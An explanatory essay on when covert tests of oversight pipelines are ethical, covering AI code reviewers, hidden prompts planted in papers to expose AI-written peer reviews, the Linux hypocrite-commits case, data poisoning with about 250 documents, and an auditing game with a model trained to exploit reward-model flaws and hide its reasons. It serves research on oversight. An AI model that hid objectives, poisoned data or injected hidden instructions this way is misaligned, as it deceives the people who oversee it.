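# When Covert Testing of AI Oversight Is Ethically Permissible

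## What is a covert test of AI oversight, and whom does it deceive?

In a covert test of AI oversight, a tester presents a fake attack to the people and tools meant to catch dangerous code, data or model behavior, without telling some or all of those people. The tester wants to learn whether the safeguards work when nobody expects trouble. Companies have long run such tests on their own computer networks with management's approval. The ethical dispute concerns tests that the organization never approved or its staff never agreed to, and fake attacks that might reach people outside the organization.

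Suppose a software company develops its product publicly on the code-hosting site GitHub. An AI model reviews every proposed change, and an engineer reads the model's verdict and decides whether to accept the change. An outside researcher, posing as an ordinary volunteer, submits a change that fixes a small bug. The change also contains what looks like a security hole, built so that no attacker could use it. The AI reviewer raises no objection, so the engineer approves the change. Nobody has told her or the company that this is a test.

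The fake hole is an inert exploit, which is planted material that looks like a real attack but is meant to be unable to cause its apparent harm. It could still cause that harm if the researcher made a mistake.

The company is invented, but its arrangement is common. According to GitHub's 2026 post *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, Copilot does more than one in five code reviews on the site, and more than 12,000 organizations run it automatically on every change. It makes no comment in 29% of its reviews, so its silence would not make an engineer suspicious. For some changes, there may be no engineer to deceive. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 AI-written changes in the more popular GitHub projects and found no recorded review for about 61% of them. Of the changes that did get a review, about 59% were reviewed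 by AI tools alone, 10% by humans alone, and 31% by both.

### Review, training and deployment

An oversight pipeline is the chain of people, rules and AI tools that checks code, data, papers or model behavior before or during use. A tester would plant different things depending on when in an AI system's life the checking happens.

A review pipeline, such as code review or scientific peer review, determines which submissions are accepted. The planted item is itself a submission, for example a code change with an inert flaw or a paper containing something a careful referee ought to notice.

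A training pipeline turns data and feedback into a model, and its overseers screen the data and examine the model before release. A tester might slip in records that resemble a poisoning attempt (data intended to teach a model hidden bad behavior), or give the auditors a model with a concealed trait. Researchers have already run the second kind of test openly. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a 2026 paper on tracking how far AI has taken over AI research, cites work in which one team embeds a hidden objective in a language model and another team tries to detect it. The second team knows it is looking for something, so the exercise is not covert. A covert test that uses planted records would usually be harder to undo than one in code review, because a tester can withdraw a code change but cannot simply delete a record from a model that has already learned from it.

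In a deployment pipeline, automatic monitors scan the logs of what AI agents do and send suspicious sections to a safety analyst. A covert test of this pipeline plants a staged episode, such as a fake log of an agent switching off a control. The log does nothing by itself, but an analyst who is deceived by it may shut down a real service.

### The people involved

Every such test has a tester, who plants the item, and a pipeline owner, the person or body with authority over how the pipeline runs and who may test it. The overseers are the people who do the checking, such as software maintainers, peer reviewers, safety analysts, or the engineer in the opening case. A third party is anyone outside the test whom it can affect, such as a user of the software or a reader of a planted paper.

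In similar terms, *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (Davis, Chen and colleagues, 2025) separates direct stakeholders, who interact with the research or are explicitly involved in it, from indirect stakeholders, who may still be affected by its consequences. Maintainers and system operators are usually direct stakeholders, while users and the wider public are usually indirect ones. The guide also counts the research team as a stakeholder because its members face legal and professional risks. This is easy to forget when a professor designs the study and a graduate student sends the fake change.

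### Who is deceived when a machine checks first

In the opening case, an AI model receives the researcher's change before any human sees it. The argument that the researcher has therefore fooled only a machine has some merit, but it fails.

In *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*, Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler (2025) define deception broadly as intentional misrepresentation, and ask in each case who deceives whom, how and why. They say deception occurs in security research when a researcher, or a system the researcher controls, makes a false or misleading statement to another party or that party's system in order to gain information or access, or to measure the response. The statement may be about the researcher's identity, motives or methods. They find deceiving a machine less troubling than deceiving a person, but add that deceiving people indirectly is still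 deceiving them.

The engineer in the opening case is one of those people. She relies on the AI reviewer's verdict and on the assumption, which the reviewer never checked, that the volunteer is trying to help. The researcher has explicitly deceived her about the volunteer's intent, through the false persona and the innocent description of the change, and has also deceived her by omission, because nobody mentions the test. *Bots as Virtual Confederates* (2016), a paper on using bots in behavioral experiments, treats omission as meaningfully different from explicit deception.

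If no engineer is involved and the AI reviewer's approval is final, the company's managers still believe that their product contains only good-faith contributions, as do colleagues who later build on the new code. If the AI reviewer rejects the change and no person ever looks at it, the researcher comes closest to having deceived only a machine. Even then, the fake flaw could affect later reviews or the figures GitHub uses to judge its Copilot reviewer. GitHub says the tool keeps a memory between reviews, and it tracks whether developers resolve the problems the tool flags.

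A covert test misleads an engineer about what she is approving even if she barely reads it. Human comments on AI-written changes don't always reflect close review. More than a quarter of those that Duma and colleagues found were instructions to an AI agent, such as a command to fix or rerun something, and their remaining "human review" category includes one-word approvals as well as detailed criticism.

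### Four facts that settle what kind of test it is

For the opening case, the facts are these:

- Who owns the pipeline? The company does. The researcher has no position there.
- Who knows about the test? Only the researcher.
- What does the researcher plant? A change with a security hole that is meant to be unusable.
- Whom can it reach? The engineer, her colleagues and, if the change ships before anyone removes it, every user of the product.

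Whom a test wrongs depends mostly on ownership and knowledge, while whom it could hurt depends mostly on the planted item and its reach. The opening case is near the bad end on all four counts, and the main thing in its favor is that the hole is inert. Changing the facts one at a time shows how much each matters.

A company might plant the change in its own system without telling the engineer. In 2026, the organizers of ICML, a large machine-learning conference, ran a similar test on their peer reviewers. They hid text in every submitted paper that would leave telltale phrases in a review if the reviewer had an AI model write it. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2026) reports that the hidden text exposed 795 reviews by 506 people who had explicitly agreed to review without AI. The organizers owned the process and were entitled to set its rules, so no outsider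 was interfering with someone else's system. But by agreeing not to use AI, the reviewers did not also agree to a hidden test of whether they kept that rule.

Opinions differ on how much that matters. When NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, used hidden text in the same way later that year, the computer scientist Sören Auer objected that "a trap that presumes bad faith corrodes the relationship" between a conference and its reviewers. Ownership answers the charge of trespass, but not this objection. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, said that researchers there had shown "overwhelming support". The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports both remarks.

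Suppose instead that a senior manager with authority over the pipeline has agreed to the outside researcher's test, but the engineer has not heard of it. The manager has given gatekeeper consent, which is permission from the pipeline owner without asking each overseer. This is what security professionals ordinarily mean by a covert test. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines covert security testing as testing without the knowledge of an organization's IT staff but "with the full knowledge and permission of upper management". The researcher is now something like a red team, which NIST also defines as a group authorized to attack a system to find its weaknesses. By these definitions, the original case, where no manager knew, is not a covert test. The wider sense of the term, which requires only that some of the people under test do not know, lets us ask whether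 permission is always necessary.

How much the engineer knows can also vary. She might have given standing consent, agreeing in advance to be tested at times she won't be told, so she knows that some change will someday be fake. If the researcher explains the purpose and risks of this particular test and she freely agrees to it, she has given full informed consent, and the test is no longer covert for her. Knowledge may differ among the people tested, too. The ICML method was public for almost the whole review period, so a reviewer who followed the news could have known about it, while a colleague who didn't was unaware of it.

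Debriefing means telling people after a test that they were deceived, how, and why. The 2026 ethics guidelines of the USENIX Security Symposium, a leading computer security conference, say that participants in a deception study should generally be debriefed even when the deception was mild. Debriefing repairs some of the damage and gives the engineer a chance to object, but she still did not agree to the test beforehand.

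In the United States, a university researcher may also need approval from an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that reviews research on human subjects before it starts. This approval does not replace the owner's permission, because the board oversees the university's research and has no authority over the company's code.

The danger to users depends on whether the security hole the researcher plants actually works. A working hole exposes anyone who installs the product until someone repairs it, and the test then differs from a crime mainly in its motive. Making the hole inert reduces that danger, perhaps to nothing, but the engineer still holds the same false belief and spends the same time on the change. The USENIX guidelines distinguish tangible harms from violations of rights, such as the right to informed consent, that cause no tangible damage. Using a perfectly inert exploit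 addresses the tangible harm to users but does not address the engineer's right to refuse.

The last thing to vary is how far the change reaches. The researcher could make the change impossible to merge, or withdraw it as soon as the engineer approves it. The test would then affect the engineer and her employer, but not users. The company could go further and run the test in a sealed copy of its pipeline. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes a measure of this type. An organization instructs an AI system to sabotage research in a sandbox that mirrors the real workflow, then records what share of the attempts its oversight catches. The paper concedes that such an experiment "does not quite measure" the organization's oversight of real work.

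It is easy to underestimate how a covert test can affect third parties. Planted material can end up in a released product, as a stranger's destructive instruction did in a 2025 release of Amazon's coding assistant Q. It can also harm people without being released. Auer told The Transmitter that he at first rejected a NeurIPS paper because he thought its authors had hidden the text in it. He withdrew the objection when he found the same thing in a second paper, and the organizers have been telling reviewers who notice the text not to penalize the papers. The authors were third parties to a test of their reviewers, and one of them was nearly penalized because of it.

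A test's reach also depends on what the tester does with the result. ICML rejected 497 papers because a reviewer tied to each submission had broken the rule on AI. Each rejection affected all of the paper's authors, including any who had kept every promise they made. If the organizers had only counted the violations and published the total, the same planted text would have affected far fewer people.

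### Finding a flaw without planting one

Much security research differs from covert testing because it looks for weaknesses that already exist and reports them. For example, *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) searched public AI software for variants of known flaws. The researchers checked their findings on their own copies, in isolated environments, without touching any live service, so they planted nothing and deceived nobody. Such work still carries a risk, since details of an unrepaired flaw can help an attacker, but the remedy is careful disclosure. The USENIX guidelines expect researchers to report a flaw to those responsible as soon as they find it, unless they have strong reasons to wait.

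Human overseers can also be studied without deception, at least in part. Duma and colleagues drew their findings about code review from existing records.

The maintainers of Linux, on whom researchers at the University of Minnesota ran the best-known covert test of code review, draw the line in much the same place. The Linux kernel community's *Researcher Guidelines* welcome research on the code and on public records of how developers work, but require an explicit opt-in for research on the developers themselves. Under the guidelines, developers who invite the public to send in changes have consented to contributions made in good faith, but an intentionally flawed one is "not consented to". A researcher who finds a real hole in the kernel is therefore welcome to send a repair, but disguising a new hole as a repair to see who notices is an experiment on the developers and requires their opt-in.

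## What can a covert test show that an announced one cannot?

The main argument for covert tests is that a developer who opts in to an experiment knows something is coming and may check more carefully than usual. If the engineer in the opening case hears on Monday that a fake security hole will arrive that week, she will probably read every change with security in mind. If she then catches it, her company learns little about how she reads changes in an ordinary week. Psychologists call this tendency to behave differently under observation the Hawthorne effect. The argument for secrecy depends on the size of the effect, and measurements of it vary widely.

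### How much difference does knowing make?

Some of the largest effects of knowing about an observer have been found in hospitals. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* compared known and hidden observers' records of whether staff at a teaching hospital cleaned their hands when they should have, using 3,047 pairs of observations matched by occupation, department, time and place. Staff complied 78% of the time when they knew about the observer and 55% when they didn't. The gap was 30 percentage points for nurses and 11 for physicians. Some of the gap may reflect differences between the observers, since most of the known ones were nurses and most of the hidden ones were medical students. In US infection-control guidance, the *SHEA/IDSA/APIC Practice Recommendation* advises hospitals not to use open observation to measure how often staff clean their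 hands in routine care.

Hospital staff already know how to clean their hands, so observation only has to make them do it. Finding a disguised flaw also takes skill, which extra effort may not supply, so medical screening is a closer comparison. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe inserted 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The 14 radiologists had agreed in writing to take part, but none reported recognizing an inserted case. They missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session they knew was part of a study, and missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in daily work.

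Cancer was also far more common in the laboratory test, where half of the cases showed it, compared with about 1% in the clinic. Evans and colleagues attribute the 18-point gap mainly to this difference, because people who search for something rare tend to give up sooner. The gap therefore doesn't isolate the effect of announcing a test. But an announced test of code review would usually change both things at once, because the engineer would know about the test and would also expect fake holes to be much more common than real ones are.

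The content of the announcement also matters. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, 62% of them software engineers, to review a code change that contained two vulnerabilities. All of them knew they were in a study. Those told to focus on security were eight times as likely to detect the vulnerabilities as those given no special instructions. A security checklist brought no significant further improvement. The gain came from knowing what to look for, so an announcement that says only "we will test you this year" should distort the result less than one that says "look out for security holes".

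Announcing a test can also change the process around the person being tested. A laboratory that recognizes a test sample may analyze it several times and report the average, although it would analyze a real sample only once. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* gives this as one reason to prefer blind tests, and *Blind testing in firearms* raises a similar concern about inflated scores in forensic laboratories. Similarly, a software company could assign all reviews to its best security engineer during the week of the test.

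### Planted errors in papers under review

Journal editors have been planting errors in manuscripts since the 1990s, both secretly and openly. In a trial published in 1998, Fiona Godlee of the medical journal *BMJ* and two colleagues added eight weaknesses to a paper that was about to be published and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied noticed an average of two. Smith (1997), the *BMJ*'s editor at the time, reported in *Peer review* that no reviewer had spotted more than five and that 16% had spotted none.

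Godlee's trial also tested secrecy directly. Four of the five groups of reviewers knew they were in a study. The fifth did not, but was otherwise treated exactly like the fourth. There was no statistically significant difference between the groups in the number of weaknesses they noticed. In another trial of peer review, van Rooyen, Godlee and Evans reported "no apparent Hawthorne effect". These results are the best evidence against the case for secrecy, but reviewers can know they are in a study of peer review without suspecting that someone has tampered with the manuscript they are reading.

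In a later *BMJ* trial, every reviewer knew which papers belonged to the study. With an ethics committee's approval, the researchers sent volunteers three papers over several months, each with nine major errors, to test whether training helped. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) reports that it helped only slightly. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that 607 reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or between 29% and 33% of the nine.

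Those figures may understate what the reviewers could do. Some may have stopped looking once they found enough to reject the paper, and others may have tried less hard because the setting was artificial. But a few reviewers discovered that the papers were altered versions of published articles, and some of them guessed that the flaws were deliberate and searched harder.

The orthopedic surgeon Seth Leopold and his colleagues ran a partly announced, partly covert test in a study published in 2010. They invented a clinical trial and wrote it up in two versions with the same five errors, identical except that one reported a benefit from the treatment and the other reported no difference. According to Science News' *Journal bias*, the reviewers, who worked for two orthopedics journals, had heard in advance that a test manuscript might reach them during the year and could opt out, but nobody told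 them when it came. The 210 who returned reviews found an average of 0.85 errors (17%) in the no-difference version and 0.41 (8%) in the positive one. They recommended publishing the positive version 97% of the time and the no-difference version 80% of the time. Secrecy about the manuscript mattered because a reviewer who knew that the researchers were looking for favoritism toward positive results could have corrected for it.

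Nihar Shah, who later led the hidden-text check at ICML, brought the method to AI research. *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review* (Khuong, Guyon et al., 2025) includes his summary of an experiment at a leading AI conference between 2022 and 2024. Shah's team wrote a paper and made three variants of it, each with one major error in a contribution the paper presented as central. The errors were in the main text, where any reviewer should have read them. The conference's program chairs collaborated on the study, an IRB approved it beforehand, and the normal review process produced 79 reviews.

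Almost none of the reviewers objected to the errors. Makkuni (2025), in *Nihar Shah on LLMs, peer review and science integrity*, reports from a talk by Shah that 54 reviewers did not comment on the faulty part, 19 thought it was sound and one questioned it. The exact share who objected is uncertain, because these counts add up to 74 and Makkuni links them to the most blatant of the three errors, while the whole experiment had 79 reviewers. But even if all five missing reviewers had questioned the error, the total would be six out of 79, or about 8%.

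The two *BMJ* trials complicate the argument for secrecy. If people check harder when they expect a test, then failing an announced test is especially strong evidence against the safeguard. Schroter's volunteers knew which papers were tests and still missed about two-thirds of the major errors, so an editor could show that peer review lets serious errors through without deceiving anyone. Secrecy matters when overseers pass an announced test, because they may have passed only because they knew they were being tested.

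### What a handful of planted items can prove

Suppose the researcher in the opening case sends the company three fake changes and the engineer catches all of them. This doesn't show that she rarely misses one, because an engineer who misses half of all such changes would still catch three in a row one time in eight (½ × ½ × ½ = ⅛).

The same reasoning works for any number of items. Call the engineer's true miss rate *m*. The chance that she catches *n* planted items in a row is (1 − *m*)^*n*. To find the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score, statisticians usually set this chance at 5% and solve for *m*:

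*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The result is the one-sided 95% upper bound on the miss rate.

| Planted items, all caught | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

For 30 items or more, dividing three by the number of items gives nearly the same answer.

Suppose the engineer misses one of the three fake holes. This proves that a fake hole can get past her, which may be all the researcher wanted to know. But her miss rate remains almost unknown, because the usual two-sided 95% interval runs from about 1% to 91%. The Minnesota researchers sent the Linux maintainers only a handful of patches, so they could not have measured how often bad patches get through.

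The formula also assumes that the planted items are independent of one another and typical of real attacks. Shah's 79 reviews all concerned variants of one paper, with three errors in total, so they are much better evidence of how reviewers handled those errors than of how they handle errors in general. In summarizing the study, Shah calls generalizability an "important limitation". A covert tester who sends 59 copies of the same trick has a similar problem, and the engineer would probably notice the pattern.

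A tester also can't just plant more items. Real attacks are rare, and if fake ones become common, overseers will catch on or begin to search differently. Evans and colleagues inserted mammograms slowly enough that cancers rose only from about 0.3% to about 1% of the cases the radiologists read. They took nine months to insert 50 cancers, and the 95% interval around the 30% miss rate still runs from about 18% to 45%. Each radiologist saw only about eight of the 100 inserted cases, too few to judge anyone individually. If planted holes could make up no more than 1% of the changes under review, a tester would need at least 5,900 changes to plant 59 of them.

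Every added item also takes up an overseer's time and creates another chance of an accident. A test with three fake changes imposes little on the engineer but is too small to measure how often she misses them. If she catches every fake change in a test with 59, the result can show that her miss rate is low, but getting it requires deceiving her about twenty times as often.

### What the alternatives lose

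A tester can avoid most of these problems by working on a copy of the pipeline. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had language models insert errors into offline copies of papers that ICML had accepted, each error serious enough to invalidate one of the paper's claims. This produced 713 test cases, far more than anyone could plant in a live conference. They then asked five AI models to find the errors. The best, GPT-5, included the faulty passage among its top ten guesses in 39.1% of cases and its top three in 19.2%. No reviewer spent time on a fake paper, and nobody was at risk of citing one.

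Testing a copy of an AI reviewer may reveal almost as much as testing the live tool, provided that the copy has the same instructions and any memory the live tool has. The instructions matter a great deal. When Shah's team gave GPT-4 their flawed papers, it consistently found one error and never found another. It found the third only sometimes, and only after the researchers steered it toward the problem. If testers tell the copy to look for errors, their results would therefore overstate how well the same model does when asked for an ordinary review, much as an announced test can overstate how well people usually review.

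Testing in a copy of the system loses more information when the question is about the engineer. The company can ask her to review fake changes in a sealed system, but she will know that none of the code is going to customers. The test would therefore not show how carefully she reads the twentieth change on a busy afternoon, or how much less carefully she checks a change after the AI reviewer has raised no objection.

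Past failures happened under real working conditions, and studying them requires no deception. A company can go back to a security hole that reached its customers and find out who approved it. But records of failure are incomplete and often vague. Xi and colleagues considered using withdrawn papers as test cases and found that the withdrawal notes often did not identify the exact error. The papers might also contain other mistakes that nobody had noticed. Another group had people mark the errors by hand, which was more reliable but expensive, and yielded 91 errors in 83 papers.

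Hindsight distorts such records too. When a patient turns out to have cancer, radiologists look back at an earlier mammogram to judge whether a colleague should have seen it. Evans and colleagues cite estimates of missed cancers that range from 10% to 35%, depending partly on whether the person looking back knows about the later diagnosis. A software company has the further difficulty that it can count only the holes someone eventually found, so it cannot work out what share its reviewers missed.

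Testers can also announce the test and hide only the target. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test at Anthropic, called a blind auditing game. Researchers taught an AI model a list of 52 invented flaws in the reward models that score a chatbot's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the flaws and to conceal its reasons. The model also exploited the other five, which convinced the researchers that it had acquired a general aim of pleasing its scorers. Four teams then investigated the model, knowing that something was wrong with it but not what.

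Three of the four teams worked out the hidden objective, and the one that failed had no access to the training data. Marks and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from four teams. By the arithmetic above, three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. The game was still a fair test of whether auditors could find a concealed objective when they looked for one, but it could not show whether an auditor with no reason for suspicion would start looking during a routine release.

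Testing training data needs another approach because planted records are hard to withdraw. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues measured how exposed some widely used web-scale datasets were to poisoning. They took control of some of the web addresses the datasets relied on and counted incoming requests, but served no harmful data. They estimated that an attacker could have tampered with 0.01% of either of two large image datasets for about $60, and they notified the datasets' maintainers.

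That study did not establish how much poisoned data an attacker would need. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this on text models they had trained for the purpose. About 250 malicious documents were enough to implant a simple hidden behavior in every model they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest had learned from more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Together, the two studies showed that attackers could reach real training data and that small amounts of poisoned data could do damage, and neither team poisoned a model that anyone was using. The studies could not show whether a particular company's screening would have caught the documents, but the company could find out by running its filters on a separate copy of its data.

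### Which claims need a live covert test?

Testers need a live covert test only to support a claim that a copy, a record or an announced test cannot support. They should therefore write down the exact claim before they plant anything. "The safeguards fail" is too vague, because it could mean that they fail sometimes, often, or only when nobody is expecting trouble.

If the researcher wants to show that a disguised hole can get past the engineer at all, the company should begin with an announced test. If she misses the hole while she is looking for it, that proves the claim, and there is no longer a reason to deceive her. If the claim concerns only the AI reviewer, the researcher can test a copy of it and run hundreds of trials. Testing whether auditors are skilled enough to uncover a hidden objective requires hiding the objective from them, but they can know about the test. To show that attackers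 could get at a company's training data, it is enough to measure how exposed the data is.

Claims about everyday vigilance are harder to support without a covert test. If the engineer catches every fake hole in an announced test, the company still doesn't know how often she would miss one in an ordinary month, and her past record doesn't show what she overlooked. The same is true of a safety analyst who performs well in drills but receives hundreds of false alarms a week. A covert test can help in these cases, but only if it includes enough items. If a researcher wants to show that the engineer misses fewer than 5% of holes but can plant only three, there is no good reason to run the test, since even a perfect result would not support the claim.

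Testing whether people follow a rule when they think nobody is checking may also require secrecy, because people who know about the check can evade it. The NeurIPS organizers told The Transmitter that they could not discuss their hidden text in detail "without eroding the effectiveness of this intervention". Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the ICML check, whose method soon became public, may have caught only the most careless reviewers. Their count therefore shows that some reviewers broke the rule, but gives only a minimum for how many did.

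Even these claims rarely require complete secrecy. The engineer must not know which change is fake or when it will arrive, but she can know that her company runs such tests. Leopold's reviewers still favored the positive paper after receiving a general warning and the chance to opt out. Evans's radiologists missed 30% of the cancers even though they had all signed consent forms.

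## What went wrong in the Linux kernel experiment?

In August 2020, two researchers at the University of Minnesota, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, sent flawed code to the developers of the Linux kernel under false names to see whether it would pass review. The kernel is the core of the Linux operating system and runs on everything from phones to servers. Anyone can propose a change, known as a patch, by email. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, read the patches and decide which to accept.

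The study resembles the opening case in most respects. The researchers had no authority over the project, nobody who ran it knew about the test, and a mistake could have reached any Linux user. It differs in that the Linux maintainers received real bugs, whereas no attacker could use the hole in the opening case.

### Five patches from two false accounts

Wu and Lu wanted to show that a malicious contributor could hide a new flaw inside a small, helpful-looking fix. They called such fixes "hypocrite commits" (a commit is a change recorded in a project's code). They had already examined 138 patches by other people that had introduced bugs, and had studied why reviewers found those bugs hard to catch. They hoped the live experiment would show that someone could introduce such bugs on purpose.

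Wu and Lu (2020) report in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)* that they found three minor bugs in the kernel, wrote a faulty fix of fewer than five lines for each, and emailed the fixes to the Linux community. As soon as a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, Wu and Lu would point out the new bug, ask the maintainer not to apply the patch, and supply a correct one.

The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board investigated and found that the researchers had sent five patches between August 4 and August 21, using two accounts with false identities (Cook, 2021). The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which had accepted a paper on the study, also looked into the patches. Its program committee reported that one was unrelated to the study and that the researchers had sent it from a false account by accident (IEEE S&P, 2021). Three contained real bugs, and the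 maintainers accepted none of those three. The fifth was part of the study but was valid, so the researchers had apparently tried to plant a flaw and produced a sound change instead.

The board checked the university's patches and found that none of the deliberately buggy code had reached the main kernel, according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*. Some of the press had earlier reported a worse outcome. The headline of CNX Software's *PhD students willfully committed known malicious changes to mainline Linux* (2021) placed the flaws in the main kernel, and PortSwigger's *University of Minnesota banned from Linux kernel contributions* also described the vulnerabilities as accepted commits. CNX Software was relying on a kernel maintainer's announcement that described the university's patches in general as "bad faith" submissions.

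Accounts still differ on whether the valid patch entered the kernel. The program committee reported that it did, but the University of Minnesota department wrote in its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) that all four study patches stopped at the review stage. Even if the committee is right, no planted flaw reached users, because the valid patch contained no bug.

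### Acceptance, protest and a late ethics ruling

The scores from the conference's four reviewers put the paper in the top 5% of submissions. One committee member briefly mentioned a possible ethical concern in a review, but nobody followed it up. Because every reviewer recommended acceptance, the committee did not discuss the paper at its online meeting.

Lu posted the paper's abstract on Twitter in November 2020, and other researchers objected. Lu replied that this was "a regular bug-patching process", except that the group had split the patching into two steps. Four security professionals and academics, including Linderud and Torres-Arias, then wrote to the conference. Their letter, *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, asked the committee to reconsider. They saw no sign that an IRB had approved an experiment on human subjects. Members of the kernel's core team had told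 the signers that they knew nothing about the work and could not easily assess its effects, since nothing publicly marked the malicious patches.

The researchers consulted their IRB only when the conference's program chairs asked them to. They had finished the experiment months earlier, and the conference had already accepted the paper. The board ruled that the study was not human-subjects research and so fell outside its jurisdiction, and the conference kept the paper. In their FAQ, Wu and Lu explained the ruling by saying that they were studying problems in the patching process, not the behavior of individuals, and had collected no personal information. They apologized for not asking sooner and concluded that researchers should never decide for themselves whether a study is human-subjects research.

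The ruling is weak evidence that the study was acceptable. When the program committee reviewed the IRB documents the following spring, it concluded that the researchers had told the board too little about the experiment. It also called its own request for the ruling a mistake, because researchers should obtain an IRB's determination before they run a study.

### The ban, and the patches that had nothing to do with the study

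On April 6, 2021, the same research group then sent the kernel five more patches, from a new project that looked for bugs automatically. The university later said that the group had sent them in good faith, but conceded that they were unnecessary and of poor quality. Edge (2021) recounts in *Intentionally buggy commits for fame—and papers* that two developers questioned a buggy patch from early April, and that the senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman took it for part of a continuing attack. He banned the university from contributing and began removing its earlier work from the kernel.

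The department's leaders learned the details of the study on April 21, more than eight months after it began. In the University of Minnesota's *Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research* (2021), they announced that they had suspended the research that day.

Kroah-Hartman proposed to revert about 190 earlier patches, which the group had sent to fix real bugs as part of projects other than the hypocrite-commits study. The board's wider review went back to 2018, and HotHardware's *Linux Technical Advisory Board Issues Findings On UMN's Shady Kernel Conundrum* counts nearly 400 patches from the university since then. Readers of LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) noted that the board thanked 85 developers for helping to check them. The maintainers kept the sound patches and removed or repaired the faulty ones. Some of the university's honest patches contained mistakes, so the review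 had some value for Linux, but nobody would have ordered it without the earlier deception.

The maintainers also made a mistake. As late as April 29, Kroah-Hartman was still using the announcement that described the university's commits as bad-faith tests. The developer Pavel Machek pointed out that nobody at the university had deceived anyone in 2021 and asked whether the maintainers owed the researchers an apology. Cook agreed that the wording should have separated malicious changes from valid fixes, and noted that the board had tried from the start to correct wrong assumptions about the older patches. *A statement on the UMN mess* (Corbet, 2021) reported that the board had already said on April 22 that the vast majority of those patches seemed to be in good faith.

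Lu, Wu and their colleague Aditya Pakki apologized on April 24 in *An open letter to the Linux community* (University of Minnesota, 2021). They wrote that not asking for permission had been a mistake, and that they hadn't asked because the maintainers would then have been "on the lookout for the hypocrite patches". In a reply reproduced by It's FOSS, Kroah-Hartman referred them to a list of actions the Linux Foundation had asked the university to take to regain the community's trust.

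Two days later the researchers withdrew the paper. In their letter to the conference, Wu and Lu (2021) explained that they did not want to benefit from an improperly conducted study or have others copy its method. By then the program chairs were preparing a committee vote on whether to retract the paper.

### What the program committee found

The committee published its conclusions on May 6, after more than 170 recorded exchanges among its members. It used the Menlo Report, a 2012 statement of ethical principles for research on information technology, as its standard and found that the study fell short in two ways.

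One problem was consent. The committee never agreed on whether the maintainers were formally human subjects, but it had "no doubt" that the study violated the autonomy of secondary stakeholders. This is the Menlo Report's term for people who are not direct subjects of research but whom it can still harm.

The study also balanced risks and benefits poorly. The committee believed that researchers could have learned as much or more, with far less potential for harm, from other methods, such as a controlled experiment on a simulated open-source project.

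It was almost as critical of the paper's technical work, finding that the description of the patches was ambiguous and in places misleading, and that the experiments gave no convincing evidence for the main claims. The maintainers had rejected the three buggy patches for various reasons "not necessarily related to the bugs themselves", so the result shows neither that review caught the bugs nor that they could have got through. Three patches were also too few to measure a miss rate.

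The conference also admitted that it had failed to act on the concern in the original review, and announced a standing ethics review committee for the following year.

### The case for the researchers

Wu and Lu maintained that they had studied a process rather than people. They wrote to the community instead of to chosen individuals, collected no personal data and blamed no maintainer. They used a random email account partly so that nobody could identify the maintainers by searching for the messages. On this view, a weakness in how Linux accepts code belongs to the project, and an outsider who demonstrates it is not experimenting on the maintainers.

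The researchers had also taken steps to protect users. They planned to withdraw each faulty patch before anyone could merge it, and they reported that in all three cases the maintainers had confirmed they would not go ahead with it. Afterwards they checked different versions of Linux and found none of the faulty patches. They admitted wasting maintainers' time, but they had kept the patches short and chosen real bugs, which the correct versions of the patches helped to fix.

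Wu and Lu's strongest argument was that people who depend on open-source software have a right to know about its risks, and that exposing a weakness often gets it repaired. In 2013 Lu had helped show that attackers could get malware past Apple's review of phone apps, and by their account Apple soon strengthened its system. An attacker would not ask the maintainers for permission, and a researcher who asked would be testing people who expected an attack.

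Some outsiders agreed. Giacomo Tesio (2021) thanked the researchers on the kernel mailing list for "a valuable discovery for all of us". A commenter on LWN thought it absurd to discuss wasted time in the language of medical experiments and pointed out that employers regularly send staff fake phishing emails without asking each employee first.

### The replies

The distinction between studying a process and studying people is hard to sustain when the process consists of people reading email. US federal rules count a study as human-subjects research if the investigator interacts with individuals and analyzes the resulting information. Feitelson (2021) argues in *We do not appreciate being experimented on* that Wu and Lu did this, since a community is made up of individuals. Their own precautions support this argument, since they hid the maintainers' identities to protect individuals from possible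 embarrassment over approving faulty code.

The plan to withdraw the flaws reduced the danger, but it still depended on people acting in time. Linderud and Torres-Arias warned that automated tools can copy a faulty change into other versions of Linux without copying the later repair. An LWN reader, HenrikH (2021), argued that nobody can know whether the researchers would have withdrawn an accepted patch, because the maintainers rejected every attempt. That may be too harsh, since Wu and Lu say they did step in. But the committee's account of why the patches failed makes it unclear how often a withdrawal rather than an ordinary rejection kept a bug out.

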